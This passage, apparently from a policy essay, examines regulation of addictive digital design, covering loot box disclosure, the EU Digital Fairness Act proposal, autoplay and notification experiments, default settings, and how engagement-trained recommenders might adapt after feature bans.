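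Voluntary rules have done little better. In *Beneath the Label* (2023), Xiao examined 100 popular games on Google's app store known to contain loot boxes and found that 71 lacked the industry's warning label. After the deadline for the UK principles passed, Xiao and Lund found that fewer than a quarter of top-selling iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed them.

Publishers can also comply with a disclosure rule without players seeing the odds. China requires publishers to disclose loot box odds, and in *Gaming the System* (2021), Xiao, Henderson and colleagues found that about 96% of popular games with loot boxes did so, but only about one in twenty displayed the odds prominently. A player who never sees the odds can't work out how much the item she wants is likely to cost.

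The EU proposal would forbid paid loot boxes, card packs and other paid random rewards when a game is directed at minors, or when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the player is under 18. Companies could judge a game's audience partly from its age rating, and industry groups say this would treat every game rated below 18 as a children's game. Since June 2026, PEGI, Europe's age-rating system, has rated games with paid random items at least 16, which moved *EA Sports FC* up from 3. Petrov points out that if the industry's reading is right, the rating meant to warn parents about loot boxes would also put the game under the ban, and a publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling them.

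Steininger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes a "huge outcry" in the industry because the rules affect the core of the free-to-play business. Two trade groups called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", and Germany's association objects that a 17-year-old would face the same bans as a 6-year-old. The age objection is fair, but a single limit is easier to enforce, and most gambling laws also treat all under-18s alike. Lost revenue is a weaker objection when that revenue comes from children paying for random rewards. Publishers can still sell the same costumes at fixed prices, though they would probably earn less.

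### What happens when one feature changes

Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues tested autoplay with 76 American Netflix users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025). Switching autoplay off significantly reduced both daily viewing and average session length. The participants were divided about whether autoplay did more harm than good. This is fairly good evidence that autoplay increases viewing, but the study was small, and the users knew that the feature was off. The study also didn't establish how much of the extra viewing they would have regretted.

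In a survey by Lukoff and colleagues (2021), 120 YouTube users said autoplay and recommendations made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. This fits the idea that taking a decision away from users matters, but the survey measured how users felt about these features rather than the effects of removing them.

Removing a feature completely can be worse than changing it. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. People who received notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed, more productive and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none had few of these benefits, and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. A law that allowed notifications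 only to be on or off would rule out batching, which worked best in this study.

A short interruption can also restore the decision that autoplay and habit remove. The app One Sec makes users wait when they try to open a distracting app, then asks whether they still want to open it. In a six-week study of 280 users (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023), people gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the distracting app, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. These users had sought out help and there was no comparison group, so the effect on ordinary users would probably be smaller.

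Reminders that are easy to dismiss can have almost no effect. A TikTok prompt that appears after teenagers have used the app for an hour cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents that NPR reported in 2024. A regulator that checked only whether an app offered a time-management tool would have judged the prompt a success despite its small effect.

The New York and California laws would replace the ranking itself. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a similar change in a much larger experiment, giving a random group of adult Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Teenagers might react differently, and the experiment can't show whether they would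 spend the time saved on sleep, friends or another app.

### Who has to act

Regulators can require an off switch, which leaves a feature on until the user acts, or require that the feature be off by default. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes a day to the viewing of each of 100 people, and 40 of them would rather not have it. Only 5% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had been using an app to limit their phone use, so assume that five of the 40 find the off switch and use it. With only an off switch, the other 35 keep losing 20 minutes a day. If autoplay is off by default and half of the 60 who like it turn it on, the other 30 go without something they enjoy.

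The two defaults disappoint similar numbers of people, but having autoplay on by default does more harm to those it disappoints. Someone who wants autoplay but doesn't have it must press a button between episodes, which reminds her each time that she could change the setting. Someone with unwanted autoplay loses 20 minutes and may not notice why. This favours turning autoplay off by default, provided that it is easy to turn back on. A ban would help all 40 people who dislike autoplay but take it away from all 60 who like it, so it is hard to justify for adults unless the harm to the minority is severe.

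The Commission considered a default of "off" for everyone but rejected it, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, objects that people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing how to hold their attention. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what most users want, because people who answer consultations, especially those who already favour action, are a poor sample of the public.

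She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tiresome that people blamed the law. Apps could avoid this by asking each user once, during setup, with neither answer selected in advance. The proposal's blacklist would help because it prohibits repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set themselves limits when the researchers guided them through it, which suggests that a well-presented choice would reach far more people than a hidden setting.

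The Commission estimates that its measures would bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, while continuing compliance would cost businesses €678 million a year. The ratio is about 20 to 1, but both figures cover the whole proposal, including its rules on deceptive design, so they don't isolate the value of the off switch. Valuing lost time also requires an assumption about how much of it people would rather have spent differently, and Allcott and colleagues found that the last few minutes of use did most people little harm.

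Others want outright bans. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* calls for "prohibitions over principles", because broad principles overload the authorities that apply them. A Dutch member of parliament has proposed banning harmful addictive features on all digital platforms (Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026)). The slow TikTok case supports EPC's argument, but Belgium's experience with loot boxes shows that even a clear ban needs an authority with the means to enforce it.

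### A recommender that finds another way

Banning a feature doesn't change the company's goal. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. Training a recommender to lengthen sessions will therefore favor other ways of doing so, even if nobody at the company intends to evade the law.

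The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, where the impulsive pull is 0.8, sessions last nine items on average and the user gains 1 unit of utility. Suppose autoplay supplies 0.2 of that pull and the content supplies the rest.

| | Pull | Average session, in items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With autoplay | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Autoplay off, same content | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
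| Autoplay off, recommender finds somewhat more gripping content | 0.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Autoplay off, recommender makes up the whole loss | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

A study that ran for two weeks after the ban would measure the result in the second row, even if the platform later recovered fully, as in the fourth. The third row seems more likely to me than a full recovery, because gripping clips only partly make up for having to press a button, and the catalogue has a limited number of them. Feature rules can therefore help even when the recommender adapts, but short experiments like the Netflix study probably overstate the lasting benefit on platforms where it adapts.

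According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act is an anti-circumvention rule that would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital-fairness chapter. This should stop a company from getting around a required autoplay switch by adding a countdown that has the same effect as autoplay. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a recommender that gradually learns to choose clips ending on a cliffhanger, since the switch would still work as the law requires.

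The New York and California laws limit the information a recommender has about each user, which prevents it from learning that user's particular weaknesses. But a platform could apparently still rank posts by how long they hold the average viewer, since that requires no information about the individual user. The EU guidelines for children address the problem more directly by recommending that explicit wishes get more weight than behaviour, which changes the system's objective. However, few users state their wishes, which is also a weakness of survey-based ranking.

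The KIDS Act instead targets a result, emotional dependency, so in principle it would cover any method a chatbot learns for producing it. Yet Roeingh notes that the Act's article on chatbots doesn't expressly address model training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and empathic enough to feel like a friend. A provider could remove every relationship feature its designers had added and still release a model that had learned to keep children talking.

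Regulators could check for such adaptation by requiring large platforms to keep a random group of users on the old design for a year and compare them with everyone else. If total use recovered while the banned feature stayed off, the recommender would have found a substitute. The substitute might just be better content, so regulators would also have to ask both groups how much of their time they regretted and how well they were sleeping to learn whether it was harmful.
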